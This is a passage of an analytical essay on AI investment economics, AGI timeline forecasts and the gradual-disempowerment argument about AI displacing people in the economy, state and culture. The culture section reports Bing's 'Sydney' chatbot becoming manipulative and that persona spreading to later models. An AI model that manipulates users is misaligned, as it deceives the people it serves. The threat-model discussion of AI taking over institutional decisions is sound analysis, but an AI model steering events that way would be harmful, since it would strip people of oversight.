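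AI companies often quote annualized revenue, which takes sales from a short period and projects them over a year. In September 2026, several news outlets reported that OpenAI's figure was $70 billion. A month later, the reported figure was $50 billion, although OpenAI had lost few if any customers. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains the difference. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some of these sales. The $70 billion was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method so that investors could compare the two companies. Both methods comply with accounting rules, but OpenAI's $50 billion is not directly comparable with Anthropic's figure.

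OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, 20% less than the company had expected. Landymore reports that OpenAI lost $13.5 billion from operations in its latest quarter. Some of the causes are specific to OpenAI, since its latest model disappointed customers and Google was taking market share. Two months of flat revenue at one company are therefore weak evidence that demand for AI has peaked.

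Anthropic took in $17 billion from July to September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue grew 47% in the quarter, down from 144% in the previous quarter. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million, mainly because it had to buy expensive compute at short notice.

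The company's net loss looks much worse. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reported a loss of $80.7 billion, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares. When its value rose, so did the value of the shares it owed the lenders, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

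Anthropic's spending commitments are a better reason for concern. They total about $895 billion, mostly for compute. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company can meet them only if it keeps growing quickly or persuades investors to cover the difference.

### Can revenue cover $700 billion a year?

Suppose that companies spend $700 billion on AI in one year and write it off evenly over five years, roughly how long the equipment might stay useful. The cost is

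$700 billion ÷ 5 = $140 billion a year,

before electricity and staff. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to $68 billion a year. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion gives $118 billion, or $138 billion if OpenAI's sales are counted by Anthropic's method. At first sight, two companies' customers already pay almost enough to cover the write-off.

However, the $140 billion covers only one year's purchases. If companies spend $700 billion every year, the annual write-off grows by $140 billion each year and reaches $700 billion in the fifth. To match that, revenue would have to grow about fivefold from $138 billion, or 38% a year for five years, and it would also have to pay for power, staff and research. If the equipment becomes obsolete after three years, the annual write-off on each year's purchases rises to $233 billion.

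The two companies' revenue also leaves out what other companies earn from AI. Meta earns its return mainly through better-targeted advertising, and Google and Microsoft sell their own AI services. The growth rates 王 reports imply that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together earned about $39 billion more from cloud computing in the third quarter than a year earlier, or $157 billion annualized. That increase alone exceeds the $140 billion. But it includes ordinary computing and Google's chip sales, and some of it is money that OpenAI and Anthropic pay for compute, so adding it to their revenue would count some dollars twice. Where OpenAI pays its cloud bills with investors' money, the cloud companies' revenue depends on those investors continuing to fund OpenAI.

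On these figures, the investment could break even if revenue keeps growing at roughly its recent pace, but probably not if growth is slow for several years.

### How many more doublings?

If spending started at $0.7 trillion and doubled every year, it would reach

$0.7 trillion × 2³ = $5.6 trillion

after three years. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so this would be almost 5% of everything the world produces. About a quarter of output goes into investment of all kinds, including houses, roads and factories, and AI would take nearly a fifth of that. After three more doublings the bill would be $45 trillion, more than the world now invests in everything. Yearly doubling therefore can't last six years unless AI makes the world economy grow far faster than it ever has.

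Actual spending is growing more slowly than that. Five American companies spent just under $500 billion in 2025, according to 华尔街见闻's *科技巨头还能烧多久？*. Goldman's forecast of $1.2 trillion for 2027 implies that spending will multiply by about 1.5 each year. At that rate, $0.7 trillion would become $2.4 trillion in three years, or 2% of world output. The world could afford this, but the companies could not pay for it from their present profits. Investors would have to decide whether the returns justified further increases long before the size of the world economy limited spending.

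### The case that this is a bubble

A bubble is a rise in prices and investment that depends more on buyers expecting further rises than on what the assets earn. In late 2025, Storm predicted that the AI boom would end in a crash, partly because of the technical and construction limits already discussed. Storm's financial argument is that costs will rise while prices fall.

On costs, Storm notes that the price of a million tokens fell by 98% in less than three years, from $20 to about $0.40. But a typical business query grew from fewer than 220 tokens to around 22,000 as models began to reason at length, so its cost roughly doubled, from about 0.4 cents to 0.9 cents. On prices, only about 5% of ChatGPT's users were paying for it, and Chinese companies offered similar models for much less. In Storm's example, a news site that processes 500 million tokens a month would pay $70 with a model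 from the Chinese company DeepSeek and $3,750 with one from OpenAI.

Storm also objects to how companies finance the boom. The chips may be obsolete within two or three years, so a company can still owe money on equipment that no longer earns much. The deals are also circular, with suppliers investing in their own customers, as some telecoms suppliers did in the late 1990s. In November 2025, American shares cost more than 40 times their average inflation-adjusted earnings of the previous ten years. The ratio had been that high only once before, at the end of the dot-com boom, after which the market lost 49%. The ratio is a poor guide to timing, though, because it had already been above 30, the level Storm treats as a warning sign, for two years.

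Others share the worry in milder forms. The economist Daron Acemoglu told Axios that the boom could slow if investment keeps outpacing demand. He called the industry's promise that the next few years will be different "not completely convincing" but did not rule it out. Axios also reported that an international group of central banks found the AI boom more extreme than the investment waves that built canals, railways and the internet.

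Investors are nervous. In October, AI stocks fell on news of OpenAI's lower revenue figure (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). Later that month, Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% in a day after it reported its negative cash flow. In December, CoreWeave fell 12% in a day after reports that OpenAI's revenue was flat.

### Revenue growth and the value of labour

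The past year's evidence counts against Storm's claim that customers won't pay. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold, even though cheaper Chinese models were available throughout. Price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters, as Storm's argument implies, but its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Storm's claim is more plausible for OpenAI, which expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year.

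Supporters of the spending also argue that software budgets are the wrong yardstick, because AI could take over work that employers now pay people to do. American output is about $32 trillion a year, and the 60% of it that pays for labour comes to roughly $19 trillion. Suppose AI did a tenth of that work and its suppliers charged a third of what the workers had cost. They would earn

$19 trillion × 0.1 × ⅓ ≈ $0.6 trillion a year,

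which would cover most of the write-offs from spending $700 billion every year. Customers in other countries would add to this.

The one-third is the weakest assumption. AI could save employers nearly $2 trillion and still ruin its investors if competition pushed prices down to the cost of running the models. Railways and airlines have often been worth far more to their passengers than to their shareholders. The one-tenth is also uncertain, because it assumes that AI becomes reliable enough to do paid work with little supervision, and AI still performs much worse in real workplaces than on benchmarks. Investors are in effect betting on the first two parts of the claim about institutions, that AI surpasses people at most cognitive work and then takes over much of it, so their investment is not independent evidence that either will happen.

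### What a crash would change

Even if Storm is right about the bubble, the future of AI depends on what kind of crash follows. AI development would end only if nearly everyone able to pay for advanced AI gave up for good, though people who predict that "the bubble will burst" often assume that the technology would disappear with the share prices. The largest builders have profitable businesses that don't depend on selling AI. OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to a source quoted by Forlini, enough to cover almost three years of losses at the current rate. Governments with military reasons to continue could also pay. The effort could end permanently if models turn out to be of little practical use, but current revenue already makes that hard to believe.

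A crash that delays progress is much easier to imagine. In two earlier crashes, investors lost money but the infrastructure they had funded stayed in use. British railway shares lost more than half their value after the mania of the 1840s, and companies never built about a third of the lines that Parliament had approved. Yet the network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1844 to about 6,000 in 1850, and trains kept running even when the lines changed owners. After the telecoms crash of 2001, new owners bought optical fibre from bankrupt companies at a fraction of its cost and later used it to carry video.

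AI equipment would lose its value sooner than rails or fibre, which last for decades, because most AI chips would be worn out or outdated after a five-year slump. The buildings and grid connections, which can take longest to obtain, would survive, so a recovery could be quick once somebody was willing to buy chips again. In the meantime, cheap second-hand compute would help universities, small companies and others who could not afford it during the boom.

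A crash could also change who makes decisions. Companies with other sources of profit would probably buy the ones without, leaving fewer competitors. Some developers might ask for public money. In 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that a government loan guarantee might be necessary. The White House adviser David Sacks warned that a reversal in AI investment could cause a recession, although he later said he opposed bailing out individual companies. A government that rescued a developer could demand safety conditions or a say in its plans, which would be harder to impose on a company that investors were eager to fund.

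Spending could also level off without a crash. A leveling off looks difficult to avoid within a few years, because spending would otherwise soon outgrow the companies' profits. Progress would still continue for some time. The four largest spenders will have invested about $1.4 trillion from 2024 to 2026. If they then held their spending at the 2026 level, they would invest as much again by the end of 2028. The amount of equipment in use would roughly double, and each new chip would do more than the one before. After about five years, most purchases would only replace old equipment, and growth in compute would come almost entirely from better chips.

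## Turning the evidence into dates

Shortages of power, chips or money look more likely to slow AI progress than to stop it. Forecasters use three methods to try to estimate when AI might surpass people at most cognitive work.

Some forecasters extend a trend, such as METR's time horizon, until it reaches a level that they equate with human ability. This assumes that growth will continue at the same rate and that the chosen level does match human ability. Others model the inputs to AI research, mainly compute and researchers' labour, and the feedback that begins when AI does some of the research itself. They have to guess how much progress each input produces. The third method is to poll people, which works only if the respondents know something about the future and understand the question in the same way.

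The resulting dates run from 2027 to 2116, partly because forecasters are dating different things.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

Kinniment and colleagues found time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. If the horizon doubles every d months, it reaches a task length of T hours after

d × log₂(T ÷ 27)

months. A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. Counting from November 2026, the dates are as follows:

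| Task length | Doublings needed | If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month | 2.6 | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| A working year | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |

The starting point matters less than the growth rate. If today's horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, the dates in the faster column move by only about four months. The required success rate matters more. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was roughly a tenth as long as its 50% horizon, and with a gap of that size, requiring 80% success rather than 50% would add a year at the faster rate.

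Growth in time horizons has sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. The latest estimate is about 110 days. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending, because companies can't multiply a large budget by ten as easily as a small one. METR's November results don't show this slowdown yet, but the reasoning behind the prediction is still sound.

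Even a horizon of a working year would not mean general ability, because METR's tasks are mostly in software. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It found similar exponential growth in other domains, but from different starting levels. Suppose the horizon in some field is a hundredth of the one in software, or about 16 minutes. That field would need 6.6 doublings to reach software's 27 hours, which would take two years at the faster rate and almost four at the slower one. Fields outside software may also be improving more slowly, since Epoch AI found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

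A year-long job is also different from a year-long task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so AI could take over a job made up of short, separate tasks long before its horizon reaches a year. An AI with a horizon of several years could still fail at a job that depends on knowing whom to call in another department.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tracked a much wider range of work. It used more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of occupations and over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, by 2030 leading models will complete most text-based tasks at a just sufficient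 quality 88% to 97% of the time. The study covers only tasks that a language model could attempt, so it suggests that AI will be able to help competently with most written work by 2030, but will still be well short of surpassing people.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Dates extrapolated from a trend line will be too late if AI starts to speed up its own development. This process, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, is called recursive self-improvement, and it is the modern version of Good's intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has built the most detailed public model of it.

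*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which the group published in August, describes a simple version. The model starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the model takes uplift minus 1 and assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that uplift was 2 and that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months. He put the end point at 20, where a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

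5 × log₂19 ≈ 21 months,

and gives a date of May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time nearer three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027. But Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for present uplift is 1.04, from a METR experiment that METR itself thought gave too low a figure. Starting there puts the date back to spring 2030.

Much of the uncertainty is therefore about how much AI helps today. Programmers can misjudge the time they save, and faster programming doesn't speed up research by the same factor. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported an average coding uplift of 4. If programming made up half of all research work, and the other half went no faster, research as a whole would speed up by a factor of

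1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4) = 1.6.

Even instant programming would only double the speed, because researchers would still have to wait for their experiments.

METR tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic, which gave it unusual access to internal data. According to Mowshowitz, METR concluded that abilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz adds that public models alone could suggest a single jump rather than a lasting change in pace.

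The finding still changed forecasts within days. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) announced that all the AI Futures Project's forecasters now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. It defines this as the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

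Their new date deserves less confidence than the number of methods behind it suggests. Simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. For the full model, the forecasters kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate and got a median of February 2027. But even the most aggressive version of that model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November, so the February date comes from the few extreme runs of a model that had just failed a test. Several of the methods also use figures from Anthropic, and an error in those figures would affect all of those methods.

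According to the news site Decrypt, however, Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and investment.

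In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. This may be consistent with the October finding, because AI could be doing a growing share of the research while the overall pace stays the same, if each improvement is harder to find than the last. If the two accounts conflict, the index is better evidence than an executive's remark. The difference between Anthropic and Google DeepMind may be real, since companies use AI differently, or it may come from how each measures progress.

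Researchers were already divided before these reports. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people in the leading companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a pilot study that asked how likely AI was to make six years of progress in two. The median answer was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records.

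### How feedback and compute pull the dates apart

Research feedback could bring the date forward, and slower growth in compute could push it back. Suppose AI needs 12 more doublings of effective compute (an invented figure) to match people at most cognitive work. Power, hardware and algorithms have together added about three doublings a year, half of them from algorithms.

| What happens | Doublings a year | Time to the milestone |
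|---|---|---|
| Recent growth continues | 3 | 4 years |
| AI doubles the speed of algorithmic progress | 4.5 | 2.7 years |
| Power stops growing, and algorithms improve at half speed | 1.25 | 9.6 years |
| Power stops growing, but AI restores algorithms to their old speed | 2 | 6 years |

The table keeps each speed fixed, but an AI system that speeds up research would soon help build a better one, so the time in the second row could be much shorter. The time in the third row could be longer if researchers run short of ideas as well as compute.

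Compute is growing fastest now, and growth in both power and spending will probably slow after 2030. If AI can automate most research before then, it will begin speeding up its own development while compute is still growing quickly. If it can't, progress may take much longer. Forecasts therefore tend to have a long tail of late dates, with the most likely year well before the median, the year by which the odds reach even. A reader who confuses the two will expect AGI sooner than the forecast implies. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later.

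### Asking forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which came out in June, the panel answered questions between 20 April and 11 May. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

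- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

Panellists estimated the probability that more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it did. The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

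The 2050 date is conditional, which is easy to miss. Combining the experts' two answers gives a chance of

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

by 2050. Even odds overall would need a conditional probability of 62.5%, which falls around 2057. This is only approximate, because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly. Panellists were also predicting what the panel would agree on, and this type of question is easy to misreport. The institute had to correct an earlier result for that reason, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

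The panel has tended to underestimate the pace of progress. In the same survey, the median forecasts for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 were between three and four hours. METR published a figure of three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. The median expert gave even odds that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from three hours to eight requires 1.4 doublings, which would take about five months at the faster growth rate and ten at the slower one.

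Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same error in many forecasts. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, since the advances they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or national output. The panel's 2050 date is therefore probably too late for ability on well-defined problems, but the record is much weaker evidence that the panel is wrong about when AI will outperform professionals in every office occupation.

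*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the views of Anthropic's staff with those of the public. The survey took place in August and covered 10,980 American adults and 1,334 employees, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Among the staff, 91% expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their present work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

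The two groups largely agree about what AI can do now, so they differ mainly in how much further progress they expect. Anthropic's staff see unreleased models, but they chose to work at an AI company and many will profit if it succeeds. Much of their work is the kind that AI does best, so even if they are right about their own jobs, they could be wrong about others, such as nursing. A single Nobel-level discovery would also be a much easier milestone to reach than the institute's AGI.

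The 2023 survey that gave medians of 2047 and 2116 shows most clearly how much the wording of a question matters. AI Impacts asked some AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the median answer to the second question was 69 years later.

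*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), attributes this gap to the time needed to put AI to work. But the question about occupations was only about whether people could build the machines, so the wording probably explains part of the gap. People may think of puzzles when they read "every task" but of surgeons and judges when they read "any occupation". The report adds that reframing a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The survey is now too old to use as a forecast, but a difference of a few years between two polls may still reflect only their wording.

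### Who expects what

The best-known individual forecasts also concern different milestones. Dario Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, co-founders of Google DeepMind, use different definitions of AGI. Ege Erdil's 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, is one of the best arguments for a late date. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), doubt that AGI is a useful milestone.

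| Forecaster | What has to exist or happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028, unless people deliberately slow development |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields | Possibly within one to two years, but perhaps much later |
| Legg, December 2025 | "Minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive work people typically can | 50% chance by 2028 |
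| Hassabis, January 2026 | AI with all the cognitive abilities people have | 50% chance by 2030 |
| Erdil, 2025 | AI that can do any job done remotely | Around 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel, spring 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every office occupation | 2050, if it happens this century |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | AI transforms the economy and society | Over decades, with no date for AGI |

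Some of these forecasts are compatible. Legg's standard is lower than Hassabis's, so both could be right. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations adopt technology slowly, which could be true even if Lifland and colleagues are right about what AI will be able to do. When METR reported in November that models did badly at work that requires judgement, Kapoor said he wasn't surprised, according to Newsroom America.

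How soon full automation will come and whether it is inevitable are separate questions. Erdil co-wrote the Mechanize essay arguing that it will come whatever people choose, yet he expected it to take decades. He thought AI still lacked several abilities that would require much more compute, and that researchers could not replace experiments with cleverness alone. Lifland and colleagues expect much faster progress, but they don't regard it as inevitable. Their forecast applies only if nobody deliberately slows development, and they want the companies to pause.

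### Who has changed their mind

In 2025 some prominent forecasters moved their dates later. Kokotajlo and Lifland did so, then moved back towards earlier dates in 2026 (*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026*, 2026). Progress in 2025 had been good but slower than they had imagined. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. Greenblatt had also thought very fast progress plausible in 2025, but in August of that year he noted that even much larger training runs had not produced any very large jumps.

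Most revisions in 2026 have been towards earlier dates. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher pointed out in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. The researcher no longer found it very plausible that AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. The best public models have since reached 27 hours on harder tasks, so far only slightly above the 24 hours that had come to seem too low.

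The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has revised its views more cautiously. It rates AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Researchers in the AI Impacts surveys had already made a much larger change between 2022 and 2023, when their forecast date for machines that can do every task became 13 years earlier.

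Sarma and colleagues think the trend towards earlier dates is more convincing because it appears across several methods. The methods are less independent than this implies, since surveyed experts read about METR's chart and modellers use it to set their parameters. The reversals of 2025 and 2026 show how strongly a year of news can affect even careful forecasters. A policy adviser should probably take the late 2020s seriously as a possible date, give the 2030s a higher probability for the broad milestone than the panel does, and still plan for the chance that it comes after 2050.

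Sarma and colleagues suggest choosing in advance which events should prompt a review of plans. One example is AI completing software projects of several weeks without supervision. If the threshold is set at 80 hours, the METR trend would reach it in about six months at the faster rate and 11 at the slower one, though AI would then succeed at tasks of that length only half the time. Another example is AI automating more than half of AI research, which outsiders could confirm only if companies published comparable figures.

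### From human level to superintelligence

Most of these dates mark the point where AI matches or beats individual people. Superintelligence would have to exceed organisations too, so it matters more to the future of institutions. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-authored, describes four possible paths from AGI to superintelligence and leaves open how much the obstacles on each would matter.

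The simplest path is to keep scaling up systems that already match people, which would depend on the supply of electricity, chips and money. Another is a new design that works better than today's, but nobody can predict when one will be found. AI systems could also improve their own successors, though experiments and training runs would still take time. Very fast takeoffs became less likely in the AI Futures Project's model when it included the time needed to train a new system with each improved method.

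The last path is large groups of AI systems working together, which could make human-level AI a match for an institution quite quickly. A company with one AI system as capable as a good official could run thousands of copies of it, limited only by its compute. Together they might do more than a ministry, even if no single copy was better than the ministry's best staff. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them checking one another's work would be less reliable than a thousand people with different training and experience.

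Genewein and colleagues cannot rule out that progress will keep accelerating over the next few years. If it does, they suggest, AGI may bring a series of large changes rather than just one. A ministry that had just reorganised its work around human-level AI might then have to reorganise again within a few years, with less time to prepare.

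## Judging whether more capable AI would displace people inside institutions

Even superintelligent AI would outweigh human institutions only if it took over the work of running them and people lost the decisive say as a result. The best-known account of how this could happen is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society as a whole could drift away from what people want even if no AI seized power and each system did what its user asked.

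The argument that more capable AI would displace people inside institutions starts from the point that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes, consent and attention. If AI can supply substitutes for these, institutions need people less, and organisations that keep people in place anyway lose out to competitors. The argument fails if AI turns out to be a poor substitute, if competition is weak, or if institutions have other strong reasons to serve people.

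### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and most consumers earn the money they spend by working. If employers paid for AI instead of workers, households would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. Strikes would lose their force because AI could do the strikers' jobs.

Earlier machines also replaced workers, but they took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still decides what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may take over both the narrow tasks and the decisions, which would leave people without more complex work to move into.

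Employers have several reasons to replace workers with AI. It takes years to train an expert, but a company can copy an AI system as often as its compute allows. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people, and few similar obligations apply to AI. If students and companies expect AI to do a job soon, they stop investing in the skills for it, which makes automation more attractive when it comes.

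The paper illustrates the process with a model based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh. In this model, wages rise at first because people become more productive at the tasks AI can't yet do, then collapse before AI has taken over every task. Several years of rising wages would therefore be consistent with the argument, which makes it hard to test early.

### A state that needs its taxpayers less

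States have depended on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who could all refuse to cooperate. An autonomous weapon would not refuse to fire on a crowd, as a soldier can, unless somebody had designed it to. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, warns in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) that a state might one day collect its revenue from data centres and use force without soldiers or police officers. It would then have little need to bargain with its people, even if they still voted.

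A hypothetical state that raises $100 billion a year illustrates how a change in the sources of revenue could affect that bargain. At first, $70 billion comes from taxes on wages, $10 billion from taxes on AI profits and $20 billion from other sources. Twenty years later, $15 billion comes from taxes on wages and $65 billion from taxes on AI profits.

| Event | Effect on yearly revenue at first | Effect 20 years later |
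|---|---|---|
| Workers who pay a fifth of wage taxes strike or emigrate | −$14 billion | −$3 billion |
| AI companies move a fifth of their profits abroad | −$2 billion | −$13 billion |
| Better schools, costing $5 billion a year, raise wages by 10% | +$7 billion | +$1.5 billion |

The workers' threat is now almost four-fifths weaker, while the AI companies' threat is 6.5 times as strong. The schools used to pay for themselves, but now they cost the treasury $3.5 billion a year, so they survive only if voters or officials want them for other reasons. No law has changed, and no one in government has to be hostile to citizens. Citizens could even be better off than before, because if total revenue had tripled, the state could pay everyone a generous income. But they would then depend on the state, which would need little from them.

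In this example, the bargaining power passes to AI companies, which people still run. For AI systems to outweigh the state, its officials and the companies' owners would also have to leave the decisions to AI.

States funded by oil are the closest real comparison. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and did not find that growing reliance on oil and minerals generally made them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is. So the source of a state's revenue probably doesn't determine by itself how the state treats its people. But even oil states have needed human officials and soldiers, so they can't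 show what happens when a state needs neither.

Competition is also weaker inside a state than between companies. A slow company loses customers, but no rival can take over the work of a slow court. The pressure on judges and officials comes instead from tight budgets and long backlogs, which legislators can relieve with more funding. Armies are the main exception, because an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not.

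### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs and customs as well as art and media. Until now, ideas have needed people to pass them on. A belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems can write, recommend and repeat material to one another, so an idea could spread without benefiting people.

The main example is a character called Sydney. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes became moody and manipulative and called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Some models from other companies then took on the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but Sydney spread without people choosing to preserve it, partly because models could reproduce it easily.

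Human culture could also flourish while losing influence. Many Indigenous artists in North America reach larger audiences than their predecessors did, yet their cultures have little influence over the states they live in.

The claim about culture is the hardest part of the argument to check. Culture shapes what people want, as the paper acknowledges, so a survey showing that users are satisfied would not settle whether AI-made culture serves them. Counting AI output can also mislead. The marketing firm Graphite estimated in 2025 that AI had written about half of newly published web articles, but that people had written 86% of the articles that appeared in Google's search results. These estimates depend on imperfect detection software, but the gap suggests that much AI text finds few readers.

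### How losses could spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of the three systems to fix a problem in another can move the problem elsewhere. If companies stop needing workers, for example, the state can tax AI and share out the money. People would keep their purchasing power but become dependent on the state at a time when it depends less on them. If the state also regulated AI media to protect public debate, it would gain power over the opinions that people use to hold it to account. Companies can also use the connections between the systems for their own ends, as tobacco companies did when they spent their profits on influencing legislation and public attitudes.

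But these connections can also help people. Workers who lose their jobs can still vote, and a government that fears them can act before its revenue changes. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down. He expects organised opposition, open conflict and countries that take different paths. He also argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before the AI exists, just as the belief that a bank will fail can be enough to cause a run that makes it fail.

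The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and resist. But they don't estimate how strong that resistance would be, and the conclusion depends on it. People are beginning to notice. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* presented the argument to a general audience, and in October the columnist Ezra Klein worried about gradual disempowerment in *The New York Times*. Public concern doesn't guarantee effective action, but forecasters who leave it out are probably too confident.

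### The "silent consensus"

Some people in the industry seem to regard the outcome as settled. In an October 2026 lecture at Harvard, Ball described a "silent consensus" that AI will surpass people and increasingly run companies and governments. He said its adherents share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He published a version of the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026).

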